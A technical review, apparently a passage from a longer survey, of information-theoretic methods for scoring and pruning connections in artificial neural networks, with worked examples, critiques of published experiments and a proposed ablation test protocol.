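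Pairwise scores can still work under favourable conditions. In *Inference of topology and the nature of synapses*, Borges, Lameu and colleagues (2018) simulated 64 nerve cells with 256 random one-way connections and recorded four million time steps. For each pair, they measured how much more information passed in one direction than in the other. The ranked values had a clear gap, and the pairs above it were exactly the connected ones. The method also worked for simulated cells wired like the worm *C. elegans*, using a version of its network with 277 neurons and 1,731 connections.

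These cells generated their own chaotic activity, and the connections were neither too weak nor strong enough to synchronise them, so unconnected cells transmitted almost nothing to each other. In a feedforward network, all activity comes from the shared input, so dependence between unconnected neurons is normal. A score based on the difference between two directions would also miss equally strong connections running both ways between two cells.

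### Transfer entropy

A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, so each neuron has a past. Transfer entropy uses this to give links a direction. If X⁻ and Y⁻ are the past activations of two neurons and Y⁺ is the next activation of the second, the transfer entropy from X to Y is

TE(X→Y) = I(Y⁺;X⁻|Y⁻)

Transfer entropy is a CMI conditioned on the receiver's own past. If X is a series of fair coin tosses and Y repeats each toss one step later, the transfer entropy is 1 bit from X to Y and zero from Y to X.

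Like any CMI, transfer entropy does not separate unique information from synergy. If Y⁺ is the XOR of X⁻ and Y⁻, the transfer entropy is again 1 bit, but X⁻ gives no information about Y⁺ unless Y⁻ is also known.

Transfer entropy can also miss a connection completely. If X alternates between 0 and 1 and Y copies it, Y's own past predicts Y's next value, so the transfer entropy is zero even though X determines Y. If Y's next value is the XOR of two independent senders' activations, the transfer entropy from each sender is also zero unless it is conditioned on the other sender.

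Differences in delay can produce false links. Suppose a neuron D sends the result of a fair coin toss at each step, and each result reaches X after one step and Y after two. X's current state then predicts Y's next state perfectly, and the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, although X sends nothing to Y. Conditioning on D's past as well removes the link, but only if that past goes back at least two steps.

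### Unique information between continuous neurons

Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables*, address the first of these weaknesses by splitting transfer entropy into its two parts. They use the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues, under which unique information is the lowest CMI among all distributions that keep the relation of each source to the target. Existing algorithms needed discrete values, so they developed an estimator for continuous ones:

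1. Replace each activation with its rank among the samples, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Fit a copula to Y and X1, and another to Y and X2. A copula is a joint distribution of ranks. It describes how two variables depend on each other but not how each is distributed alone.
3. Write the joint distribution of all three as the product of these two copulas and a third one, which describes how X1 and X2 depend on each other for a given Y.
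4. Keep the two fitted copulas fixed and vary the third until the CMI is as low as possible.

The definition leaves the third copula free. Pakman and colleagues give it a Gaussian form with a single parameter, which a small neural network adjusts for each value of Y. One term of the CMI has no simple formula, so a second network supplies an upper bound, which the procedure minimises. The Gaussian form and the upper bound both tend to make the estimate too high. The other parts of the decomposition follow by subtraction from estimates of mutual information.

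Because the result is based on ranks, it does not depend on the scale of the activations or on whether they have passed through a function such as tanh. ReLU activations would need extra care, since many of them tie at zero.

#### Tests on known cases

For Gaussian variables, the estimates differed from those of an exact formula by at most about 0.015, for values up to about 1.75. Pakman and colleagues then used 3,000 samples from a neuron that computes Y = tanh(w1·X1 + w2·X2), with w1 = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.3 between the inputs. The input with the larger weight had all the unique information. Redundancy and synergy were highest when the weights were equal.

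The synergy figures in this test are doubtful. The neuron has no noise and tanh is invertible, so the true CMI is infinite. Unique information cannot exceed the mutual information between one input and Y, which is finite, so the synergy must be infinite. The finite estimates reflect the smooth copulas that the method fitted to the samples.

#### A chaotic network

The next test used a simulated network with a known structure. Three neurons followed the Rössler equations, a standard chaotic system, and drove a group of 100 neurons with equal weights of 0.1. The 100 neurons also had random connections among themselves but none back to the three drivers. Pakman and colleagues observed the drivers and only three of the 100, as if the rest could not be recorded. For every observed pair, they decomposed the information that both neurons' present activations gave about the next activation of one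 of them.

The future of the drivers correctly depended only on the drivers. Information from the drivers about a driven neuron's future was entirely synergistic, so it was useful only in combination with that neuron's own state. Redundancy appeared only within each group. The sum of unique and synergistic information matched the transfer entropy computed by a separate software package, apart from estimation bias.

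Pakman and colleagues conclude that the decomposition recovers the network's effective connectivity. Under the stricter definition used earlier, it recovers directed functional connectivity that matches a known structure. Transfer entropy alone had already identified the direction between the two groups, so the decomposition added the type of each link, not the map itself. The test covered only six neurons in one network.

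#### Networks trained on XOR

The last experiment used trained networks with two inputs, five recurrent tanh neurons and one output. The inputs were points from 4, 6, 8 or 10 clusters arranged in a circle, with labels that alternated from one cluster to the next. With four clusters, this is the XOR problem. Each network received a point for one time step and had to output its label ten steps later. Pakman and colleagues decomposed the information that each pair of recurrent neurons gave about the output, using 1,000 test points per network. The paper reports 20 networks per task in one place and 5 in another.

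On average, unique information, redundancy and synergy all rose with the number of clusters. But networks with the same design and training differed in their balance of unique information and synergy. Those with much unique information contained neurons that could classify a large part of the input space on their own, which networks with more synergy lacked.

The results for single neurons show how little the weight reveals. In one network trained on eight clusters, two hidden neurons had almost the same output weight and similar mutual information with the output:

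| Hidden neuron | Output weight | Mutual information | Unique information | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.57 | 2.93 | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| 5 | −0.62 | 3.39 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

Neuron 5 had the larger weight and the higher mutual information, but when it was paired with each of the other neurons, it provided on average almost no information that its partner did not. The synergy figures should again be treated with caution, because two activations normally narrow the two-dimensional input down to a few points, which makes the exact joint information infinite.

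### Pruning recurrent networks with noise

Moore and Chaudhuri introduced a simpler way to find redundant connections in recurrent networks in 2020. Their rule, noise-prune, needs only the weight of a connection and the activity of the two neurons it joins. One adds random noise to the network, records the fluctuations of all neurons, and gives the connection between neurons i and j a probability of being kept:

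p = K · w · Var(xi − xj) for a positive weight

p = K · |w| · Var(xi + xj) for a negative weight

Var is the variance, K determines how many connections remain, and values above 1 count as 1. If both neurons have a variance of 1 and no correlation, Var(xi − xj) is 2. If their correlation is 0.9, the value falls to 0.2, so a positive connection of the same weight is a tenth as likely to survive. The idea is that two neurons that fluctuate together much more than their direct connection explains probably also influence each other by other routes or share inputs, so a strong functional link counts against a positive connection.

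The rule then keeps or removes each connection at random with these probabilities and divides the surviving weights by p, so that each connection's average weight over many repetitions stays the same. This can get around the problem of duplicates, because random selection tends to leave a few connections from each interchangeable set, and the division strengthens them.

For certain linear and rectified-linear networks with symmetric connections, the rule provably preserves the eigenvalues, which govern how the network's activity grows, decays and oscillates. The proof does not cover ordinary trained networks. Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, tested the rule on 24 of them, three for each of eight tasks that involved working memory, timing or sequences. Each network had 512 tanh neurons and 261,632 recurrent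 connections. They removed 10% to 80% of each network's recurrent connections and, without retraining, measured the share of its original accuracy that remained.

| Method | Average share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Noise-prune, strengthening limited to a factor of 3.7 | 0.89 |
| Noise-prune | 0.86 |
| Size of the weight, with random selection and strengthening | 0.86 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon, adapted to recurrent networks | 0.80 |
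| Noise-prune scores with a fixed cutoff | 0.75 |
| Size of the weight with a fixed cutoff | 0.69 |
| Noise-prune probabilities shuffled among connections | 0.34 |
| Random removal | 0.09 |

Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the activity of the whole network to estimate the damage from removing each connection, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Senthil and Chaudhuri applied it in a single pass, and it might do better with repeated passes.

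Because the networks were not retrained, these results are better evidence about the original connections than the accuracies reported for *MINT* and SNACS. But they only moderately support the covariance term. With a fixed cutoff, it improved on the size of the weight by 0.06. With random selection and strengthening, the difference was 0.006, which could be due to chance. The difference rose to 0.027 when both methods had a limit on strengthening, but Senthil and Chaudhuri chose those limits using the same networks.

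The source of variation mattered more. Computing the covariances from ordinary task activity, without added noise, lowered the average from 0.86 to 0.76. Task activity also correlates neurons that merely respond to the same stimulus, which may explain the drop.

### Maps of trained networks

In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, Hintze and Adami look for relays, groups of hidden neurons that pass information from the input to the output. They search by shrinking a set of neurons step by step, using coarse-grained activations. They also assembled a network from smaller, specialised ones, so the groups found can be compared with a known division of labour. They conclude from knocking out neurons that the relays are critical to the network's function.

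#### Functional connectomes

In *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025) asked whether the map as a whole can be used to tell how a network was trained. They trained 80 networks on each of three image sets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. In each group of 80, 20 networks used batch normalization, 20 used dropout, 20 used an L2 penalty, and 20 used none of these common methods for making training more stable or reducing overfitting. The map consisted of the absolute correlations between all neurons in the fully connected hidden layers, computed from images not used in training.

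Songdechakraiwut and Wu raised the threshold gradually instead of choosing one value, and recorded when the graph broke into separate pieces and when it lost its loops. For 192 neurons, this gives 191 values for the pieces and 18,145 for the loops, which together make one for each pair of neurons. An algorithm then sorted the 80 maps into four clusters, and they measured purity, the share of maps whose training method is the most common one in their cluster. Purity averaged 0.78 for MNIST, 0.87 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.88 for CIFAR-10. Clustering the raw correlations gave only 0.32, 0.34 and 0.51. One likely reason is that the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so neuron 5 in one network doesn't correspond to neuron 5 in another, while the list of thresholds doesn't depend on the numbering.

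In a second study, Songdechakraiwut and Wu made a separate map for each class of image and sorted 200 maps at a time into ten clusters. Purity, the share of maps that belong to the most common class in their cluster, was between 0.46 and 0.57. This is well above the roughly 0.2 expected from random clusters. They give the random figure as 0.1, which is too low because purity counts whichever class happens to be most common in each cluster.

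These maps distinguish training methods and, less reliably, classes of images, but they do not identify connections. They use pairwise correlations, which also link units that are connected only through other units or driven by a common source, and the clustering never uses the weights.

#### Ensembles in a spiking network

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) compares inferred functional links with the network's weights. It uses a spiking version of ResNet18, in which each neuron either fires or stays silent at each time step. The network classifies images from the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 with 72.18% accuracy. The researchers recorded about 8,000 neurons per layer while showing the network 10,000 test images for four time steps each, which gave 40,000 values per neuron. They scored pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers by how often the two fired together, adjusting for their firing rates.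 A pair counted as linked only if its score was more than four standard deviations above the average from 150 circular shifts.

About 7.8% of neuron pairs passed in an early pair of layers, 7% in a middle pair and 13.9% in the last. The paper applies no further correction for the number of tests, but this hardly matters. Roughly 7,500 active neurons per layer make 56 million pairs. If the shifted scores follow a bell curve, chance would produce about 1,800 links, compared with the almost four million in the map of the middle layers.

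In early and middle layers, pairs with a direct weight were more likely to pass than pairs without one. In the last pair of layers, the two groups became comparably likely to pass. Even where pairs without a weight are much less likely to pass, more of them can pass in total because there are so many more of them. With 64 channels and 3×3 filters, an early neuron can receive direct connections from at most 576 of the more than 7,000 neurons in the sample. Pairs without a weight were more likely to pass in late layers than in earlier ones, but this does not require any hidden route between the neurons. Late neurons respond to whole objects, so two of them may fire together because both detect the same object.

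The researchers define a neuron's ensemble as all the neurons in the previous layer that have a significant link to it. A neuron usually stayed silent until an unusually large part of its ensemble fired at once, and its firing probability then rose steeply, much like a ReLU. Knowing which members had fired predicted the neuron's response only slightly better than knowing how many had. This suggests that the members are largely interchangeable, which would leave little unique information in any one link. The ReLU-like curve did not fit every neuron well, and one analysis excluded 5,946 neurons in the middle layers for this reason.

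The most instructive control shuffled the trained weights within each layer. In early and middle layers, the share of significant links hardly changed, although the characteristic responses disappeared. In deeper layers, ensembles no longer formed. A large number of significant links therefore does not by itself show that the network has learned anything.

### What the known wiring can verify

In an artificial network, the weights show whether two functionally linked neurons are directly connected and in which direction the signal travels. They also show whether any path exists between the two neurons. If none does, as with neurons in the same layer of a feedforward network, the dependence between them must come from a shared source.

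This check is not very informative in fully connected layers. Every neuron there has a weight to every neuron in the next layer, so any link between the two layers counts as correct, even one drawn at random. Precision is informative only in networks where many weights are missing, such as convolutional or pruned networks.

A missing link isn't necessarily an error either. An accurate functional map should leave out the connections of silent ReLU neurons, for example. A method that found every non-zero weight would reproduce the structural map, which the researcher already has.

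We also cannot use the wiring to confirm that a connection's information is unique, because the weights do not show whether that information is duplicated elsewhere. The earlier test with two identical copies of one neuron also works for maps. Both copies' connections should appear in a map based on mutual information and be absent from one based on CMI.

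## Testing scores by removing connections

Most of the scores and maps so far come from observing a network as it runs. The most direct way to check them is to remove a connection and record what changes. In an artificial network, this means setting one weight to zero and running the same inputs again. A score that predicts the result can save a researcher thousands of these tests, but for several reasons, a score may not match the effect of removing the connection.

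### M-information flow

In 2020, Venkatesh and colleagues defined a way to trace information about a named variable, the message M, through a network. If Xi is the signal on connection i, the connection has M-information flow when

I(M;Xi|XS) > 0 for at least one set S of other connections in the same layer

The set S may be empty, so a connection whose signal depends on M by itself always qualifies.

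The definition allows any set because information about M should not vanish from the network at one layer and reappear at a later one. Venkatesh and colleagues tried three simpler definitions and, for each one, found a small network in which it fails. In these networks, M is a fair bit, each Z is an independent fair bit, and ⊕ stands for XOR. A neuron in the next layer recovers M by combining the signals. The table shows whether the layer before it contains any information about M under each definition.

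| Signals in the layer | Nothing known | One other signal known | All other signals known | Some set known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M⊕Z and Z | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| M⊕Z1⊕Z2, Z1 and Z2 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| M⊕Z twice, Z twice | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first row, neither signal alone gives any information about M, but each reveals M once the other is known. In the second row, a signal reveals M only once two others are known. In the third row, conditioning on the whole layer, as SNACS does, detects no information about M because every signal has an exact copy. To detect the information in one M⊕Z signal, the conditioning set must include one of the Z signals and leave out the other M⊕Z.

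The chain rule shows why the final definition meets the requirement. The information that a whole layer carries about M is

I(M;X1,…,Xn) = I(M;X1) + I(M;X2|X1) + … + I(M;Xn|X1,…,Xn−1)

Each term is the information about M that one connection carries, given some set of the others. If no connection has M-information flow, all the terms are zero and the layer as a whole carries no information about M. Later layers compute their activations from this one, so they can't carry any either.

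Venkatesh and colleagues also prove a stronger theorem. If the signals leaving an output neuron depend on M, at least one path runs from the inputs that carry M to that neuron with M-information flow on every connection. The theorem assumes that M enters only at the input and that the researcher knows the exact distribution of all signals. In practice, a single CMI wrongly estimated as zero can break the path. The theorem also doesn't imply that a connection with M-information flow affects the output.

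### A score for trained networks

The 2020 definition gives only a yes or a no. For their 2021 experiments, Venkatesh and colleagues needed an amount, so they took the largest CMI that a neuron V reaches over all sets S of other neurons in its layer:

F(V) = max over S of I(M;XV|XS)

As mentioned earlier, they then multiply this by the size of the outgoing weight w, a step they call heuristic:

F(connection) = |w| · F(V)

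Taking the maximum counts both synergistic and duplicated information in full, because S can include whichever partner makes V informative and leave out any duplicate of V. Each sender therefore scores 1 bit about the output in both the copy example and XOR. F(V) is the most information V adds to any set S, so a high value does not mean that the information is unique. Finding the maximum exactly is practical only in narrow layers, since a neuron in a layer of 512 has 2^511 possible sets.

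Multiplying by the weight also makes the scores depend on arbitrary scale again. Rescaling a ReLU or leaky ReLU neuron by a factor of ten, as described earlier, can cut the scores of its outgoing connections to a tenth without changing the effect of removing any connection.

### The 2021 pruning experiment

Venkatesh and colleagues tested the score on classifiers trained with biased data. They measured information flows about the true label and about the protected attribute separately. They measured the output's bias as how accurately the attribute can be guessed from the network's prediction. With two groups of equal size, an accuracy of 50% means no bias.

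The first data set was artificial and had three features. Two of them gave information about the label for only one of the two groups, while the third was equally informative for both. The researchers used half of the 10,000 data points for training and the other half to measure the flows. They trained 100 networks from different starting weights, each with one hidden layer of three leaky ReLU neurons and two output neurons.

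The second data set, Adult, comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Sex was the protected attribute. The researchers selected 10,600 records so that two-thirds of the men had high incomes and two-thirds of the women had low ones. One network had the same design as before, with education, working hours and age as inputs. The other was larger, with five inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons.

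The third task used four MNIST digits. The network had to distinguish 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s, and the "protected attribute" was whether the digit was odd or even. The training data contained twice as many 9s as 4s and twice as many 8s as 5s, so the predicted class was correlated with parity. The network had five hidden layers of six neurons each and reached about 98% accuracy, with a bias of around 65%.

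#### Removing one connection at a time

The researchers removed each connection separately, leaving all others in place, and did not retrain. The table gives the correlation between a connection's score and the change in accuracy or bias after removing it. A negative value means that removing connections with higher scores lowered accuracy or bias more. The columns are ordered from input to output, and the MNIST analysis left out the connections from the pixels.

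| Network | Flow and effect | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | Accuracy | −0.35 | −0.20 | | | |
| Artificial data | Bias | −0.47 | −0.03 | | | |
| Adult, small | Accuracy | −0.77 | −0.11 | | | |
| Adult, small | Bias | −0.52 | −0.18 | | | |
| Adult, larger | Accuracy | −0.57 | −0.51 | −0.04 | | |
| Adult, larger | Bias | −0.62 | −0.48 | −0.10 | | |
| MNIST | Accuracy | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
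| MNIST | Bias | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.12 |

The score accounts for 59% of the variance in how removal affects accuracy for the first connections of the small Adult network, which is a strong result for a purely observational measure. It never accounts for more than 4% in the MNIST network.

In all the smaller networks, the score is least predictive for the connections into the output. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the two output neurons encode the same two-way decision and each removal affects only one of them. For the MNIST network, they suggest that a single connection rarely matters much in a network that large. Five layers of six neurons is tiny by current standards, so the result is a reason for caution about ranking single connections in bigger networks.

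The experiment does not test whether the size of the weight alone predicts the effect of removing a connection as well as the score does. Removing a larger weight usually changes the receiver more, whatever the signal contains, so weight size may explain much of the correlation. The very low p-values in the appendix don't resolve this, because their calculation treats the connections of one network as independent observations, although many of them share a neuron.

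#### Removing several connections gradually

In a second test, the researchers looked for connections that contribute much to bias and little to accuracy. They ranked connections by

|w| · (flow about the attribute) / (flow about the label)

and gradually reduced the weights of the highest-ranked ones to zero. They did the same for whole neurons, using the ratio without the weight. They also did it for paths from input to output, ranking each path by its lowest-scoring connection. As a control, they used the inverse ratio, which picks connections that matter more for accuracy than for bias.

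On the artificial data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points on average, while accuracy fell by only 2 points. With the inverse ratio, accuracy held steady at first and then fell, while bias rose. The results on the Adult dataset were similar, but the inverse ratio lowered accuracy quickly and raised bias only modestly. Removing whole neurons worked better than removing the same number of separate connections. The MNIST network showed similar trade-offs, but the researchers had to remove more neurons or connections to achieve them.

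The inverse ratio is a weak control because it is easy to do better than a deliberately bad ranking. Random selection is a fairer comparison. Venkatesh and colleagues report this comparison for the small Adult network, using flows from the fast Gaussian estimator. The random curve lay between those for the ratio and its inverse, so the ranking by bias and accuracy flow contained useful information.

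Removing connections can also reveal a bad estimator. On the artificial data, where the label depends nonlinearly on the features, rankings from the Gaussian estimator produced erratic curves. On Adult, the same estimator overestimated the information but gave nearly the same trade-offs as the classifier-based estimates. The order of the scores matters more than their size in bits when choosing which connections to remove.

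### Where information flow and removal disagree

Venkatesh and colleagues give two counterexamples to explain why they relied on experiments instead of a proof.

In the first case, a neuron's activation depends strongly on the protected attribute, but all its outgoing weights are zero. The neuron has a high score, but removing it changes nothing. Multiplying by the weight solves this case, but the same problem can occur one layer later. If a connection leads to a receiving neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, the connection's score can be high even though its signal never reaches the output.

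In the second counterexample, one signal gates another. A ReLU neuron receives a bit M and an independent signal W, each with a weight of 1. W is 0 half the time and −2 the other half. When W is 0, the output equals M. When W is −2, the sum is always negative, so the output is 0. W carries no information about M, whatever else in its layer is known, so its score is zero. With W connected, the output carries 0.311 bits about M, as in the AND example. Removing the connection from W makes the output always equal M, so it carries the full bit.

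A score that uses the receiver's activation as its target would detect the gate, because W supplies 0.5 bits about the output given M. A score for a named variable identifies connections whose signals contain information about that variable, but it can miss connections that control whether that information gets through.

#### An impossibility result

M-information flow also occurs on some connections whose signals don't depend on M, such as the one carrying the random bit Z in the first row of the table of small networks. In *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover compare this measure with counterfactual influence. M has counterfactual influence on a signal if changing M alone, with every other source of randomness held fixed, would change the signal in at least one case. By this standard, M influences M⊕Z but not Z. Counterfactual influence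 also guarantees unbroken paths from input to output.

No observational measure with this guarantee can always agree with counterfactual influence. The proof uses a network in which M⊕Z travels to the output along one path and Z along the other. If M is 0, the two signals are (0,0) or (1,1), each equally often. If M is 1, they are (1,0) or (0,1), again equally often. For each value of M, swapping the two signals leaves the possible pairs and their frequencies unchanged, so a measure computed from the recorded values must treat the two paths the same. The guarantee requires at least one path to receive credit, so both must, including the one that carries only Z.

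Venkatesh and colleagues show that trying to improve the result by tracing paths back from the output, and discarding any that do not lead back to M, can also fail. If a neighbouring connection carries both M and Z, the connection with M⊕Z has no M-information flow, because the neighbour's signal already determines M. The search can then discard a signal that depends on M and keep one that carries only Z. They consider this network very unlikely in practice. They also propose conditioning on functions of the other signals, for instance on Z alone when a neighbour carries M and Z. This would fix the example, but in general there are too many possible functions to check.

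But counterfactual influence poorly predicts the effect of removing connections. In the network used for the proof, the output neuron needs both signals to recover M, so cutting either connection destroys all information about M at the output. The observational measure counts both connections and so predicts this correctly, while counterfactual influence misses the one that carries Z. Counterfactual influence can also count useless connections. If M⊕Z stays in the network but every record of Z is lost, M still influences the signal, but no later neuron can recover M from it.

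Counterfactual influence also has a practical limit. A programmer can easily change an input bit and rerun a network, but if M is the class of a photograph, no single change to the photograph changes its class from cat to dog and leaves everything else the same.

### Replacing one signal with an independent draw

*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) defines a measure of the strength of a single connection. The experimenter cuts the connection and feeds the receiver values drawn at random from the sender's usual distribution, while the sender's other connections still carry its true activation. This is more precise than randomising the whole neuron, which would disturb all its receivers at once.

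For a sender X, a receiver Y and the receiver's other inputs Z, the distribution of Y after the cut is

p_cut(y|z) = Σ p(x′) p(y|x′,z), summed over all values x′ of the sender

The strength of the connection is the divergence between the receiver's behaviour before and after the cut:

strength(X→Y) = Σ p(x,y,z) log2[p(y|x,z) / p_cut(y|z)]

The strength is zero if the random signal makes no difference to the receiver. If X is the receiver's only input, the strength equals the mutual information between X and the receiver.

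Janzing and colleagues prove that the strength is never less than the CMI:

strength(X→Y) = I(X;Y|Z) + Σ p(y,z) log2[p(y|z) / p_cut(y|z)]

The second term is zero when X is independent of the other inputs. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* confirms that the strength then equals the CMI. When the inputs are correlated, the second term can make up most of the strength.

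#### The Gaussian example

Take again the receiver Y = X1 + X2 + N, with inputs of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.1. Before the cut, an observer who knows both inputs is uncertain only about the noise. After the cut, the random replacement for X1 acts as further noise, so the variance of Y given X2 is 1.1. The strength is therefore

½ log2(1.1/0.1) = 1.73 bits

The strength is 1.73 bits for every correlation r between X1 and X2, because the replacement is independent of X2 whatever the value of r. The CMI, however, falls towards zero as r approaches 1. At r = 0.99, the CMI is 0.13 bits, and the second term supplies the other 1.60 bits of the strength.

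CMI compares the receiver's true behaviour with p(y|z), the best possible prediction from the other inputs. This prediction can use the correlation between X1 and X2 to fill in for the missing X1. The strength compares the true behaviour with p_cut(y|z), the behaviour of the unchanged receiver when X1 no longer matches X2. CMI therefore helps test whether the other inputs could take over the connection's role. The strength measures how much the receiver, as it is now, depends on the connection.

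Suppose X2 is an exact copy of the bit X1, and the receiver has a weight of 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. X2 predicts the receiver perfectly, so the CMI of X1 is zero, even though the connection from X1 is the only one that affects the output. Cutting that connection leaves the output unrelated to both inputs. The strength correctly gives 1 bit to the connection from X1 and none to the one from X2. Retraining after the cut could give X2 a weight of 1, which would restore the output. A low CMI can therefore be a good sign that a connection can be pruned with retraining, but a bad predictor of the effect of removing it without retraining.

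#### Joint removal

The strength of several connections together is not the sum of their separate strengths. Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with a simple error-correcting code, in which a receiver takes the majority vote of an odd number of copies of one fair bit. With three copies, the values are:

| Connections cut | Strength |
|---|---|
| Any one | 0 bits |
| Any two | 0.415 bits |
| All three | 1 bit |

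Suppose three connections each cast a correct vote, the majority decides the output, and cutting a connection makes its vote random. Cutting one connection doesn't change the output, because the other two votes are still correct. Cutting two makes the output wrong a quarter of the time. Testing the connections one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters.

XOR shows the opposite pattern. Cutting either connection alone makes the output useless for recovering the original result, so each connection has a strength of 1 bit, and the two together also have a strength of 1 bit. Adding the separate strengths would count the same damage twice.

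When cutting several connections, the experimenter has to draw each replacement independently. For example, if the two inputs to XOR are always equal, the output is always 0. If the replacements were also equal, the output would stay 0 and the cut would seem harmless. With independent draws, the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the joint strength is 1 bit.

#### Limits of the measure

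In a network without noise, the strength of a connection with continuous signals can be infinite, for the same reason as the CMI, so measuring it still requires choosing a noise level or bin width. Estimating the strength means comparing two samples, one from the normal network and one with the sender's values shuffled on the connection under study. Janzing and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method on simulated linear systems and found a clear bias for some connections. The errors were largest at very low noise, where the true strength grows without limit.

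The independent draw also produces combinations of inputs that never occur in the data. At r = 0.99, the cut raises the standard deviation of the difference between X1 and X2 from 0.14 to 1.41. This doesn't matter for a simple sum, but in a deep network, later neurons may respond to these combinations in ways that reveal little about normal operation. A large effect could therefore be due to the unusual replacement rather than the importance of what the connection carries.

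### Removing neurons in order of their information

Removing a single connection or neuron often has almost no effect in a large, redundant network. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) therefore ranked neurons by information and removed them cumulatively, starting from either end of the ranking. They set the removed neurons' activations to zero, did not retrain the network, and compared the results with removing neurons in random order.

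Their networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and those for CIFAR-10 had four hidden layers of 250 or 500. They averaged results across 50 networks per setting for the first two data sets and 35 for CIFAR-10. For each neuron, they recorded only whether its activation was above or below a threshold, which for ReLU means whether the neuron was active. They used this to compute three scores for the neuron: its entropy, its mutual information with the class, and a measure of how well it singles out one class. Dividing the activation into more levels gave similar curves.

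When all neurons in an MNIST network were ranked together by how much information they carried about the class, removing the lowest-ranked neurons did more harm than removing neurons at random. The difference was very large in networks trained with dropout. This seemed to support an earlier claim by Morcos and colleagues that informative neurons are not important for classification.

Amjad and colleagues attributed this to differences between layers. Neurons in the first layer detect general features and individually carry little information about the class, while neurons in the second layer are more informative and more redundant. Pruning by a single ranking across both layers therefore removes almost all the neurons in the first layer before any in the second, so the second layer loses the features it needs.

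When they ranked the neurons within each layer separately, the relation mostly reversed. In ReLU networks, removing a layer's most informative neurons usually did more damage than random removal, and removing the least informative ones did less. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Such scores should therefore be compared only within a layer.

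The relation was weaker in sigmoid networks and in networks trained with batch normalization. Inactive neurons also explain part of the success in wide layers. In the third hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 made classification impossible, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. Any score that separates active from inactive neurons would pass this test, so passing it is weak evidence for information measures in particular.

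Amjad and colleagues also computed every score for one neuron at a time, which they note misses both redundancy and synergy. They recommend partial information decomposition for future work. The natural follow-up for single connections would be to remove them in order of CMI score, recomputing the scores after each step.

### Compensation after a removal

A connection can be important even if removing it has little effect, because other parts of the network may compensate. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative neurons before the network lost its ability to classify, yet 100 of those same neurons were enough for full performance. Removing any small group of them would have suggested that the group did nothing useful.

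They also cite experiments by Meyes and colleagues on a network with two hidden layers, in which removing two neurons together often did more damage than the two separate removals combined. We would expect this if the neurons were redundant, as in the majority vote.

Venkatesh and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for one of their results on artificial data. When they removed the connections most responsible for accuracy, accuracy held steady at first while bias rose. They think connections from more biased neurons may have compensated.

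Here, "compensate" can mean either that other connections carried the same information before the removal or that later neurons change their activations in response to it. In a feedforward network, removing a connection can affect only the receiving neuron and the neurons in later layers. The network for the artificial data has a single hidden layer, so the other hidden neurons kept the same activations, and the output came to depend more on them.

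In deeper networks, both kinds of compensation are possible. Telling them apart requires recording the activations of later neurons before and after a connection is removed. The experiments above compare only the accuracy or bias of the output, so they are evidence of redundancy but do not show an active response.

### A test protocol

The following procedure avoids most of these problems. It applies to any score for single connections.

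1. Compute the scores on one set of inputs and test removals on another. Fix the target, the conditioning set and the noise level or bin width beforehand.

2. Remove connections one at a time, without retraining. Record the change in the receiver's activation as well as in the network's output, since a connection may affect its receiver strongly and the output not at all. In a layer with 262,144 connections, a random sample is enough, provided it covers the whole range of scores.

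3. Repeat the removals with different replacements. Setting a signal to zero also shifts the receiver's average input, which setting it to its mean avoids. An independent draw keeps the signal's usual range and corresponds to the strength defined by Janzing and colleagues. If the ranking of effects changes with the replacement, the choice of replacement explains part of the result.

4. Compare the score with simple baselines. One is the size of the weight, and a better one is the weight multiplied by the standard deviation of the sender's activation, which does not change when a ReLU neuron is rescaled. The information score should predict the effects of removal better than these do, or still predict differences between connections for which they are equal.

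5. Report the results for each layer separately. To judge how reliable they are, compare several independently trained networks, because connections within one network are not independent observations.

6. Remove connections jointly. Take growing sets from the bottom and from the top of the ranking, and compare each with random sets that take the same number of connections from every layer. For scores that depend on the other senders, such as CMI, compute the scores again after each step.

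7. Test selected pairs for interaction by subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect. A positive difference suggests redundancy and a negative one suggests synergy. A layer with 262,144 connections has about 34 billion pairs, so it makes sense to start with those whose senders are strongly dependent.

8. If the claim is that other inputs could replace a connection, carry out one more test and report it separately. After the removal, refit only the receiver's remaining incoming weights and bias so that its weighted sum comes as close as possible to the original. For an exact duplicate, this restores the receiver completely. If the fit fails, the other senders may still contain the information, but in a form that a single neuron cannot use.

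## Applying the measures to large language models

Most of the experiments so far used layers of at most 512 neurons or filters. Layers in language models often have thousands, so computing an exact score for each connection is impractical. Researchers therefore score larger parts of these models or use approximations.

### What exact scores would cost

Two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each have about 16.8 million connections between them, and each connection's CMI is conditioned on the other 4,095 sending neurons. Finding one neuron's M-information flow would require comparing 2^4095 sets of other neurons, a number with 1,233 digits.

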